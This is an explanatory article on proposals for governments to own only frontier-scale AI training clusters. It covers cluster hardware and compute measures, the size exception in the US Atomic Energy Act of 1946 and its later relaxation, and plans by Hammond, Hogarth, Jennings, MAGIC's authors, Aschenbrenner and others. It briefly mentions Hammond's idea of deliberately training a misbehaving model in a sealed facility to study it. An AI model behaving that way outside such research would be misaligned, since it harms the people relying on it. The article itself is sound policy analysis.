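# State Ownership Limited to Frontier-Scale AI Training Clusters

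## What a frontier training cluster is

State ownership limited to frontier-scale AI training clusters is a proposal for a government to own or hold only the few computing facilities large enough to train the most capable AI models. Everything smaller, from a university's machines to an ordinary commercial data center, would stay private. Several writers have suggested versions of this since 2023, some with the US nuclear law of 1946 in mind. Depending on the version, the state might take title (legal ownership of the machines), take custody (holding or supervising machines that someone else may own), or only issue licences. All of the versions assume that one can tell the largest training facilities apart from the rest of the computing industry.

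### Chips, racks and networks

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training it mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers together. An AI chip does many of these multiplications at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia designs most of those. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium respectively. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 large systems, identifies AI chips by their dedicated circuits for this kind of multiplication, very fast memory, and support for the low-precision number formats that AI training uses.

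One chip is far too slow to train a frontier model, so builders join chips in layers. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* describes the layers at Fairwater, the company's site in Wisconsin. Several chips sit on a server board, and the servers fill a cabinet, or rack. Each rack holds 72 Nvidia GPUs, which exchange data at 1.8 terabytes a second and share 14 terabytes of memory, so software can treat the rack as one giant chip. Links of 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second join racks into pods and pods into a cluster, so chips exchange data much more slowly between racks than within one.

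The network matters this much because the chips all work on the same model and must repeatedly combine their results, so a slow link leaves expensive hardware idle. Distance also slows communication, so Microsoft stacked the Fairwater racks on two floors to shorten the cables. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that each rack at the sister site in Atlanta draws about 140 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hundred American homes, because the designers packed the chips as densely as liquid cooling allows.

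A training cluster is a group of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together. A data center is a building or campus that may or may not contain a training cluster. The usual cloud data center runs websites, email and business software for many unrelated customers. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes Alistair Speirs, a manager at the company, contrasting the millions of separate applications in such a data center with the "one complex job" in the new facilities. Training clusters are also wired differently. Glenn Lockwood, in notes on Microsoft's supercomputers of a few years ago, explains that joining 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs took an extra layer of network equipment. Only training justified the expense, so Microsoft's standard GPU clusters went without it.

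The boundary of a cluster is less clear in practice. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, counts buildings as one AI data center if they are near each other (usually within 10 kilometers) and share an owner or operator, whether or not they are networked together. An operator can also divide one site among several jobs, or link several sites for a single job. Defining a cluster in a statute is therefore a separate legal problem.

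### Total work and speed

Two measures with nearly the same name run through the whole subject. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures how much work a training run takes. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster works. The relation between them is simple:

**training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization)**

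Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Colossus, a cluster that xAI built in Memphis, was the fastest known AI system in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues report that it had 200,000 chips and a peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10^15 per chip. If we assume 40 percent utilization for illustration, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 / (2.0 × 10^20 × 0.4) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. At the same utilization, a cluster with a tenth of the chips would need a little under five months. Summit, the US government machine that was the world's fastest in 2019, had less than a fiftieth of Colossus's speed and would need about two years.

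The effect of a size cutoff, the legal line above which state ownership applies, depends on its unit. A cutoff in FLOP/s or chips limits how fast anyone outside the state's facilities can train, while a cutoff in FLOP limits how much training they can do. An owner with twenty thousand chips can finish the same run as one with two hundred thousand, but it takes longer.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100. The conversion uses peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, roughly twice its 16-bit rate. The measure is rough, because two chips with the same rating can perform differently on a real job.

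### Pre-training, post-training and inference

Pre-training is the first stage of making a model and traditionally the largest. The model receives a long stream of text cut into small units called tokens, predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the actual one, and adjusts its numbers slightly. This happens trillions of times.

Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behavior. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Microsoft says that training has changed from a single job into a range of workloads with different hardware requirements.

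Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. Developers now also let models use more computation on hard problems before answering, a practice that had become widespread by the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The same chips can do all three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, whereas research and training took the larger share in 2024. "Training cluster" in this sense describes what a machine is doing or could do, and its owner can change its use without moving any hardware.

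### The largest sites and their owners

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. These were the five largest by computing capacity in Epoch AI's database as of late November 2026, with the users that Epoch AI listed in June:

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
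| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to the power figures. The figures are also estimates, and according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. The table ranks sites, and Epoch AI warns that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster. No public source gives a comparable ranking of the clusters inside.

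If operators ran the whole of Colossus 2 as one cluster, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 40 percent utilization, the run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a day by the formula. The original Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, would have taken a week under the same assumptions. In the twenty months between, the capacity of the world's largest site grew about sevenfold. That capacity has doubled roughly every seven months since August 2024, though Epoch AI expects nothing much bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Because any fixed number goes out of date quickly, "frontier-scale" can only mean "among the largest in use at the time".

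Costs have risen with size. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of the 2025 Colossus at $7 billion. The website Tech Jack Solutions, citing Epoch AI's May 2026 database, gives $35 billion for New Carlisle at 1.1 gigawatts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that most of the cost of such clusters is computing equipment, with land, labor and buildings a minor part. It also reports that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on building compute clusters in 2026. A state that took ownership of a frontier cluster would therefore mostly be buying chips, which become outdated quickly.

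All five owners are companies, which is fairly new. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and private firms had about 40 percent of the computing capacity in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. By 2025 the private share had reached 80 percent and the public share had fallen below 20. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but the direction is hard to doubt. The public share fell because companies' total capacity grew faster, at 2.7-fold a year compared with 1.8-fold for governments, by Epoch AI's figures. Scientists used the early public machines mainly for research, not for large training runs.

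Ownership is also concentrated in a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of AI models, rent nearly all of theirs. If the government took title to the machines at New Carlisle, it would be taking them from Amazon, which rents them to Anthropic for training models.

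Public money has started to return. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank CNAS, counts more government-backed AI infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. But Epoch AI finds that companies own most of what is called "sovereign AI", and the publicly owned machines are smaller. Jupiter, the German supercomputer, has 24,000 GPUs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) expected the European Union's planned "gigafactories" to have somewhat over 100,000 chips each by 2027.

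The five sites in the table add up to about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025, and they have sold many more since. If a government took all five sites, well over three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity would stay with its current owners. Supporters can cite that as a sign of restraint, but it also leaves a great deal of hardware outside the policy.

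### Why regulators look at hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for governing AI through its hardware. Its nineteen authors come from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes. The paper credits earlier work by Tim Hwang (2018), but later writers cite the 2024 version. It starts from the inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms, computing power and the people who work with them. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Computing hardware is physical, and the paper identifies four properties that make it easier to govern.

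A frontier training cluster is detectable. Their example was an Amazon machine of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts. Colossus 2 draws about fifty times as much, so this part of the argument has grown stronger. By September 2026, Epoch AI had located an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing capacity using only open sources and satellite pictures. A government with access to utility records could presumably locate more. Still, an owner could hide a facility underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite pictures don't show which model a facility is training.

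A frontier training cluster is excludable because whoever holds the chips can cut off a user by unplugging the network or the power. While one party is using a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. By contrast, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Computing power is measurable ("quantifiable", in the paper's term). Inspectors can count a cluster's chips, look up their speed, and use the training-time formula to calculate the most training the cluster could do in a month.

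Finally, a frontier cluster depends on a concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of those chips, a figure that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeated in 2025. The argument is weaker today for chip design. Sastry and colleagues cited an Nvidia share of over 90 percent in data-center GPUs, but Google now fills its sites with TPUs and Amazon deploys Trainium.

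Large clusters have these properties much more than single chips do, which is why the paper argues that a regulator should act at the training stage. Training a model takes a facility that is very hard to miss, while running one copy of the finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Once the model's weights have leaked or been published, copies can run almost anywhere, and finding them all is nearly impossible.

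Sastry and colleagues surveyed a range of measures, including mandatory reporting, a chip registry, limits on networking between chips and a joint international AI project, but did not call for state ownership. They said they disagreed among themselves about which measures were desirable. They warned that controls on computing could concentrate power, and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone. The ownership proposal follows that advice but adds that the state should own the large clusters. This addition needs a separate argument, because a facility that is easy to find, count and switch off is also easy to regulate while a company owns it.

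## The size limit on state ownership in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In 1946 the US Congress faced much the same choice about nuclear plants, between government ownership and regulation of private owners. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it the owner of any plant that could make enough material for a bomb. Smaller plants that were useful for research could stay private. This exception is easy to miss. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early US nuclear regulation, describes the ownership of nuclear materials and plants simply as a government monopoly.

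### The rule for production plants

An atomic bomb in the 1940s needed either uranium 235 or plutonium. Enrichment plants separate uranium 235, a rare form of uranium, from the common form, uranium 238. Plutonium forms when uranium 238 absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor. The 1946 Act classed uranium 235 and plutonium as "fissionable material" and let the Commission add others.

Section 4(b) made it illegal for anyone to own a facility for producing fissionable material, except as Section 4(c) allowed. Section 4(c)(1) made the Commission the exclusive owner of all such facilities except those that met two conditions. The facility had to be useful for research and development, and it had to be too slow, "in the opinion of the Commission", for its operator to make enough material for an atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time".

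The size condition amounts to a small formula. The state owned a research facility if:

**potential production rate × reasonable period ≥ quantity needed for one weapon**

Congress put no number in any of the three places. It left the judgment to the Commission, which could presumably change the threshold without a new law as reactors and bomb designs improved. The rate was also the *potential* rate, so running a large reactor at a tenth of its power would not have brought it under the exception. A test based on capacity suits AI chips fairly well, since their use can change too. The wording is less clear on whether the Commission should count several small plants under one operator together.

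Section 4(e) required a licence to manufacture or acquire a production facility, but waived this requirement for research inside the United States. On paper, the owner of a small research facility could therefore manufacture or acquire it without a licence.

Very little private nuclear research took place before 1950, partly because the basic facts about reactors were secret. The best-known civilian reactor of the period was at North Carolina State College in Raleigh. According to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *State's On-Campus Nuclear Reactor* (2016), the 10-kilowatt reactor was the first research reactor that an academic institution designed, built and ran. The Commission approved the project in 1950, and the reactor started up in September 1953. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The First Temple of the Atom* reports that more than 6,000 people visited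 in the first year and that a physics student with a guest book provided security. The reactor seems to be the sort of facility that the exception in section 4(c)(1) was meant for, but it is unclear whether the Commission relied on that section.

### The rules for material

Section 5 of the 1946 Act was much stricter, giving the Commission title to all fissionable material in the country, with no minimum quantity. Someone who lawfully made a gram of plutonium in a private laboratory would receive compensation and might get permission to keep it on the premises, but could not own it.

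The Act also limited the amount of material that the Commission could distribute. Section 5(a)(4) required it to distribute enough for "widespread independent research", but never enough for any one applicant to build a bomb. Supplying the material gave the Commission leverage over reactors that it did not own. The Raleigh reactor, for example, ran on bomb-grade fuel, which the Commission agreed by contract to supply. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, the Commission delivered the fuel only after the college had settled every outstanding safety question and passed a final inspection.

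Congress applied a lighter rule to "source material", mainly uranium and thorium before enrichment. Private owners could hold it, but they needed a licence to transfer or receive it once it was out of the ground, unless the Commission considered the quantity "unimportant". The Commission could require reports on the material, but not where reporting would discourage prospectors from looking for new deposits.

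An AI law modeled on section 4 of the Act would cover the largest machines. If the law were modeled on section 5, it would cover what the machines produce, so the state would also own trained models, including those from small clusters. That policy would be far broader than state ownership limited to frontier-scale clusters.

### Safe and dangerous activities

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American plan from earlier in 1946 for the international control of atomic energy, made the case for a partial monopoly. It proposed that an international agency have a monopoly on "dangerous" activities, while nations, companies and universities would be free to carry on "safe" ones. David Lilienthal, who helped write the report, became the Commission's first chairman later that year.

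Lilienthal and his colleagues thought a total monopoly would be "hard to live under". It would disrupt ordinary industrial practice, and the resulting irritation might eventually erode support for the whole scheme. They also expected it to cause some of the suspicion and deceit that had turned them against a system of national plants under international inspection. Finally, if outsiders could work in much of the field, the agency's experts would have people to talk to and compete with, which would help against "bureaucratic inbreeding and over-centralization". That last argument applies to AI with little change, since a government that owned every cluster, large or small, would have nobody outside to learn from.

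The report defined safe activities as those "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons" with a minimum of supervision, whatever their operators intended. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or if "subtle alterations" to the plant would let it do so. The three problems were getting the raw material, producing uranium 235 or plutonium, and turning these into a weapon. Amounts of material that were small compared with a bomb's needs did not count as dangerous, and neither did plants with a low rate of production. The test in section 4(c)(1) of the Act is nearly the same.

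But size was not the only test. The report relied heavily on "denaturing", which meant mixing fissionable material with something that made it unsuitable for explosives but still usable as reactor fuel. Here is how the activities sorted:

| Safe, in some cases with supervision | Dangerous |
|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Mining and refining uranium |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Enriching uranium |
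| Power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts with denatured fuel | Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it |
| | Research on atomic explosives |

The report classed some very large power reactors as safe. It estimated that a government that diverted the fuel of one such reactor would need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons, which would give other countries time to react. Research on explosives was dangerous at any size. Small research reactors were safe even in large numbers, because combining the fuel from many of them would still give no practical way to make a bomb. A rule for AI clusters based only on size is cruder than this, and its defenders would need some other reason to believe that many small clusters cannot together do the work of a large one.

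Congress departed from the report by leaving uranium mining in private hands, under the licences for source material, although the report had put mining on the dangerous side of its line. The report did not treat that line as final. It said that better techniques might make denatured material usable in bombs, and that the line in general "will not stay fixed". An agency deserved confidence, it argued, only if it was competent to keep re-examining the line.

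### The retreat from ownership

State ownership of the large plants was easy to establish in 1946 because the government already owned them, so no private industry had to give anything up. The Commission took over the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the plutonium reactors at Hanford from the wartime bomb project, and kept private contractors to run them. By contrast, companies own all five of the largest AI sites.

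The pressure to relax the law came from the prospect of nuclear electricity. Mazuzan and Walker trace it partly to Lilienthal, who left the Commission in February 1950 and by June was complaining in *Collier's* magazine that no Soviet industry was more thoroughly state-owned than American atomic energy. That summer the chemical company Monsanto offered to build reactors at its own expense, sell the electricity, and let the government buy the plutonium. Other companies followed. At the Shippingport demonstration power plant in Pennsylvania, which the Commission funded in 1953, the law still required the Commission to keep title to the reactor, while a local utility owned the turbine and bought the steam.

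The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* ended the size limit by letting a company own a plant of any size if it could get a licence. Section 41 kept the Commission as exclusive owner of all production facilities, with the old exception for small research plants, but added a second exception for any facility that the Commission had licensed. Commercial licences ran for up to forty years, and the Commission could not give one to a company under foreign control or to anyone whose licence would harm national security.

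The purpose of the size test also changed, from determining who could own a plant at all to helping to determine who needed a licence. Under the new definition, a machine counted as a "production facility" if the Commission found that it could make material in a quantity "of significance to the common defense and security", or in a way that affected public health and safety.

Congress still required the government to own the fuel. The Commission argued that this made little sense once companies owned the reactors. But, as Mazuzan and Walker recount, the congressional committee in charge of the bill believed that Congress would never accept private ownership of enough material for weapons. For ten years, companies could own reactors but could only borrow the fuel, and the Commission could charge them for it.

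*Public Law 88-489* (1964) ended mandatory government ownership of fissionable material by letting private parties own it under licence. It also barred the Commission from leasing fuel to commercial power reactors after June 30, 1973, so their operators would have to buy it. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called mandatory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The government kept its powers to regulate both material and plants. State ownership lasted longer for enrichment, the step closest to a bomb, than for fuel. The same law let the Commission enrich privately owned uranium for a fee in plants that the Commission owned.

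Section 2061 of title 42 of the U.S. Code still makes the Commission, which ceased to exist in 1975, the exclusive owner of all production facilities. It still exempts research facilities too slow to make a weapon's worth of material "within a reasonable period of time". It also exempts licensed facilities and those of the United States Enrichment Corporation, which Congress added to the section in 1992 and which became a private company in 1998.

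Supporters of state-owned AI clusters can fairly say this history shows that a size-limited monopoly is legally possible and that Congress could loosen it gradually. But as other readers have noticed, little of the loosening had to do with the danger.

 

By 1954 both superpowers had tested far more powerful weapons than those of 1946. Congress relaxed the law because companies wanted to build reactors and officials feared the Soviet Union would be the first to offer nuclear power to other countries. Critics of state ownership can point out that licensing replaced it for most purposes.

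### The missing bomb quantity

The 1946 limit was workable because a nuclear explosion needs a minimum amount of material. If a lump of plutonium is too small, too many neutrons escape through its surface and the chain reaction dies out. The exact minimum depends on the material and the bomb's design, but the Commission was in a good position to know it because its own laboratory at Los Alamos designed the bombs. Its engineers could work out from a reactor's plans how much plutonium it could make in a year, and compare that figure with the minimum before construction began.

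The same form of test is easy to apply to AI. FLOP/s measures the rate and FLOP measures the total, and the law could again let an agency define the "reasonable period." If the agency set the critical total at 10^26 FLOP and the period at 90 days, then at 40 percent utilization the state would own any cluster with a peak rate above 10^26 / (7.8 million seconds × 0.4), or about 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is about 32,000 chips of the kind in the original Colossus. With a period of one year, the threshold would fall to about 8,000 chips.

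The 10^26 threshold is a problem because it is only a round number. Models generally become more capable as developers train them with more computation, but nobody has found an amount that separates harmless models from dangerous ones. Data, algorithms and post-training also affect what a model can do. Unlike a bomb's worth of plutonium, which makes only one bomb, a single training run produces a model that anyone with the weights can copy.

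The nearest counterpart would be a test based on a particular ability. For example, the state might own any cluster that could, within a reasonable period, train a model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. This test has the same structure as section 4(c)(1) and gives the threshold a purpose. But an agency could not calculate the necessary computation from physics. It would have to estimate the amount from models that developers had already trained and tested, and the estimate would fall as algorithms improved.

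An agency could still draw a line by judgment, as the Commission did. But the phrase "in the opinion of the Commission" gave the Commission less discretion than it seems to, because any physicist with the right clearance could check that opinion against what a bomb requires. The same phrase in an AI law would leave the agency much freer to choose which companies lost their clusters, and would give those companies much weaker grounds for challenging its choices.

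## Proposals to confine the largest training runs to government-owned sites

Since 2023, a number of writers have proposed that governments take over some part of frontier AI, and many have borrowed a name from nuclear history, such as "Manhattan Project" or "Atomic Energy Commission". Few of the proposals resemble section 4 of the 1946 Act, under which the state owned everything above a size limit and private owners kept the rest. Samuel Hammond's plan of May 2023 resembles it most clearly. An October 2023 plan for a single multinational facility, called MAGIC, has a similar structure and includes a numerical size limit, but an international body would own the facility. Ian Hogarth and Charles Jennings wanted public control of the most advanced systems but did not define them by size. The plans for a national AI project from 2024 and 2025 have no size limit and do not specify who would own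 the machines.

### Hammond's three tiers

Hammond, an economist, explained his plan in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a blog post for the Washington think tank where he works. The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture, with officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency overseeing it. The venture would start by sorting AI research into three tiers, modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories:

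| Tier | Work in the tier | Rules for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Using or extending existing large models, which covered nearly all commercial products | Carry on as before |
| Orange | Building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best | Disclose plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, keep model weights private |
| Red | High-risk research, including the largest training runs | Do those runs only in secured, government-owned data centers |

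The state would own the data centers for the top tier, where companies would run their own Red projects under official oversight and also follow a shared plan for building and testing the most powerful models. The sites would have no connection to outside networks (an "air gap"), to keep a dangerous model off the internet. Hammond also wanted other government data centers where academics could study the inner workings of large models and agencies could train models on sensitive data. Unlike the Red sites, these would not have a monopoly on any kind of work.

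Hammond suggested sorting training runs by the amount of computation they use, but he gave no figure and left the details to negotiation. He expected that the threshold might have to be lowered if someone found a more efficient way to train. His only reference point was GPT-4, which was then two months old. Models "incrementally more powerful" than GPT-4 were Orange, so anything much more powerful was presumably Red. Every leading developer has since gone far past GPT-4. If Congress had adopted the tiers as written and never revised them, all frontier training would now take place on government sites, along with much training well below the frontier.

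Hammond's rule applies to training runs, unlike the 1946 Act, which applied to plants. A company could own a cluster as large as Colossus 2 and serve customers with it, so long as it did its largest training runs at government-owned sites. The government would not have to take anyone's property, and Hammond wrote only about building new sites. But the rule is harder to enforce than a limit on cluster size, because an inspector can count the chips in a private cluster but would need to know much more to tell what they are being used for.

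Hammond wanted the government to train models far larger than companies could afford, not to slow AI down. The models would include some that the government had reason to think dangerous, because he saw no other way to learn what such models could do years before they became commercial. In a sealed facility, researchers could deliberately train a model to misbehave, which he considered too risky for a private firm. He also thought the project would be cheap, estimating that several billion dollars would pay for models at the limit of what scaling could do. By comparison, the highest estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million, and the Manhattan Project had cost $24 billion in today's money.

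That part of the argument has become less plausible, because a single frontier site such as New Carlisle now costs more than the whole Manhattan Project did, and the largest technology companies are building several. A government that wanted to stay years ahead of them would have to spend on the same scale. The Red sites would more likely host runs the companies would have done anyway. The state would still control security, but it would not get the early look at future models that Hammond mainly wanted.

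He also argued against licensing, because established companies would shape the rules and bad actors could use open-source models. But his own Orange tier is fairly close to licensing, and he accepted that the disclosure rules would have to apply to every AI company under US jurisdiction.

### Hogarth's Island and Jennings's commission

The investor Ian Hogarth had made a related suggestion a month earlier in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (reposted by Today in the Markets). Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and held shares in Anthropic. He used "God-like AI" to mean a system that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. In his thought experiment, "The Island", anyone trying to build such a system would have to work inside a highly secure, air-gapped facility. Attempts elsewhere would be illegal, and companies could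 sell a system "off-island" only if it was provably safe.

Hogarth wanted narrower AI to stay in private hands but be regulated. He compared the Island to the strict controls on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and narrow AI to new drugs, which must pass clinical trials before they can be sold. Hammond's Green tier is much more permissive.

Hogarth's criterion for the Island is what developers are trying to build, and he gave no computing threshold. That criterion would have been easy to apply in 2023, when the leading companies openly said they were aiming for general AI, but a company could presumably avoid it by no longer saying so.

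He did not say who would own the Island either. His precedent was Cern, the European particle physics laboratory, which belongs to an intergovernmental organization, and he supported "a practical plan to transform these companies into a Cern-like organisation". Under that plan, several governments would jointly own whole companies, not just their largest machines.

Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, preferred American control. His 2023 Politico essay, *There's Only One Way To Control AI* (reposted by Portside), called on the United States to "nationalize key parts of AI". He rejected the alternatives because he thought that a pause would mainly help China, that the free market could not be trusted with a runaway AI, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow for the technology and too burdensome for small companies. He proposed what he called the "Truman option",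 a presidential plan centered on a new "Humane AI Commission" of experts.

The comparison with Truman's Atomic Energy Commission has had some influence. In *To Whom Does the World Belong?*, Tanglao (2024) quotes a Boston Review essay in which Alexander Hartley cites Jennings while asking whether companies should be able to hold patents on AI at all.

It is unclear what the new commission would own. Jennings wanted the government to take over the most advanced AI models, which he called the "nuclear reactors" of AI. In the terms of the 1946 Act, however, a model is more like the plutonium than the reactor, so this part of the plan has no size limit. He also wrote of taking control of "certain critical domestic AI resources", as he said Roosevelt had done with parts of General Motors during the war. Those resources could well include data centers.

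James Erwin, of the lobby group Americans for Tax Reform, took the model to mean that government would own the infrastructure and private companies would operate it. He argued in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* that the Atomic Energy Commission was a bad example to follow. On this reading, Jennings was proposing something close to Hammond's Red sites, but Jennings's essay gives no size cutoff, only the phrase "most advanced".

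### One facility for the whole world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a treaty that would make one multinational institution the only place in the world where anyone could train a model with more than a set amount of computation. They suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Governments that signed would order cloud companies to block larger runs and would check each other's enforcement. These governments would also monitor the supply of AI chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out.

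As under Hammond's plan, companies could keep data centers of any size and would lose only the right to do large training runs in them. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted narrow AI to "flourish" outside the facility. But their threshold is based on computation, regardless of a model's purpose, so it would also block a narrow model that needed a very large run.

Member states would support the facility jointly, which suggests that the consortium would own the machines. The consortium's own scientists would do the research, and they would be subject to background checks, secrecy agreements and a ban on similar work after they left. This is a much bigger change from the present industry than Hammond's plan, in which company staff would continue company projects in a government building.

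The aims differ too. Hammond wanted the state to train larger models than anyone else, as soon as it could. MAGIC would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, look for designs that researchers could prove safe, and build more capable models only after they had proved a design safe.

Not long before the paper came out, 10^24 FLOP was at the frontier. Hogarth's essay lists it as the computation used for the largest model of 2022. It is tiny by today's standards, since at 40 percent utilization, Colossus as it stood in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, could finish such a run in about three and a half hours, and 320 of those chips could do it in 90 days. Five racks of the kind Microsoft installed at Fairwater hold more than 320 chips.

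At its suggested threshold, MAGIC would no longer be limited to frontier-scale training and would cover work that many universities and start-ups can afford. Raising the threshold would restore the limit, but Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. They cared more about keeping dangerous models out of private hands than about keeping the monopoly small. Their choice makes sense if an old threshold is still roughly where the danger begins, but it means that the public monopoly grows every year.

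They did not discuss whether such a treaty was politically feasible. Later proposals with similar aims, including a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several licensing bills, rely more on supervision and permission than on public ownership.

### National projects with no named owner

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would be running the development of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called this mainly a forecast, but he clearly favored it. He argued that no private company could protect its models from Chinese spies, and that letting a chief executive command something so powerful would be as unacceptable as letting one command the nuclear arsenal.

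Aschenbrenner did not expect "literal nationalization", though he did not rule it out. He thought the cloud companies, the AI developers and the government might form a joint venture, with the companies in a role much like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The core researchers would move to a secure location, and the project would build a "trillion-dollar cluster". He did not say who would own it. Boeing owns factories and sells aircraft to the government, so by analogy companies could own the cluster while the state controlled the models. He admitted the plan was "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since private firms make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one.

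Aschenbrenner's Project has no limit on cluster size. He wanted it to "use every GPU we can find", which could include small clusters as well as large ones. Private companies could develop civilian uses of superintelligence, but only after the dangerous early period had passed.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its 2024 annual report that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, with long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommended that the Secretary of Defense give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority under the rules for defense supplies. Together these formed the report's first recommendation, which is quoted in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional.

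A DX rating gives the government priority in buying goods and services but does not let it seize anything. As the newsletter explains, this priority could apply both to Nvidia's new chips and to time on the chips already in private data centers. The government could therefore use a large part of the country's computing capacity, in clusters of any size, without owning any of it. The recommendation doesn't mention ownership of the machines. Neither it nor the rest of the nearly 800-page report specifies who would lead the program or whether the companies would merge.

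*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers the practicalities in much more detail. The Harris brothers, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They also toured a data center with former special forces operators. One of the operators thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The brothers concluded that a national project would need a new data center with security built in from the start.

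Their report has a chapter called "Project ownership", but it is about which part of the government should be in charge. They chose the Department of Energy for its experience with supercomputers, secrecy and nuclear materials. Most of the specialists, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a project day to day. The department would therefore supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while the existing AI companies did the technical work.

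Harris and Harris come a little closer to the question of ownership in their chapter on funding. Large technology companies were about to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and the brothers doubted that the government could pay for everything. Under their plan, private investors would keep funding more capable AI and earn returns when the project sold a model that was safe to release, while the government would pay for security, control and oversight. Investors who pay for a cluster usually expect to own it, but the brothers did not say whether these investors would. They also left open whether to nationalize the companies, although a researcher at one company had privately urged them to recommend it.

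Harris and Harris give strong reasons to protect the largest clusters, but they would need a further argument to show that the state must own them. A government can set security standards for a private building, post guards there and inspect the equipment.

### Public AI alongside private clusters

Some proposals would have the state own large AI machines without restricting anyone else's. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt University paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, argues that the US government should own and run its own data centers, train its own models and hire its own engineers. These would "coexist alongside private ones". The paper contrasts this with existing federal programs, which it describes as too small and too dependent on private technology. The National AI Research Resource, for example, gives academics access to computing power that AI companies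 have contributed.

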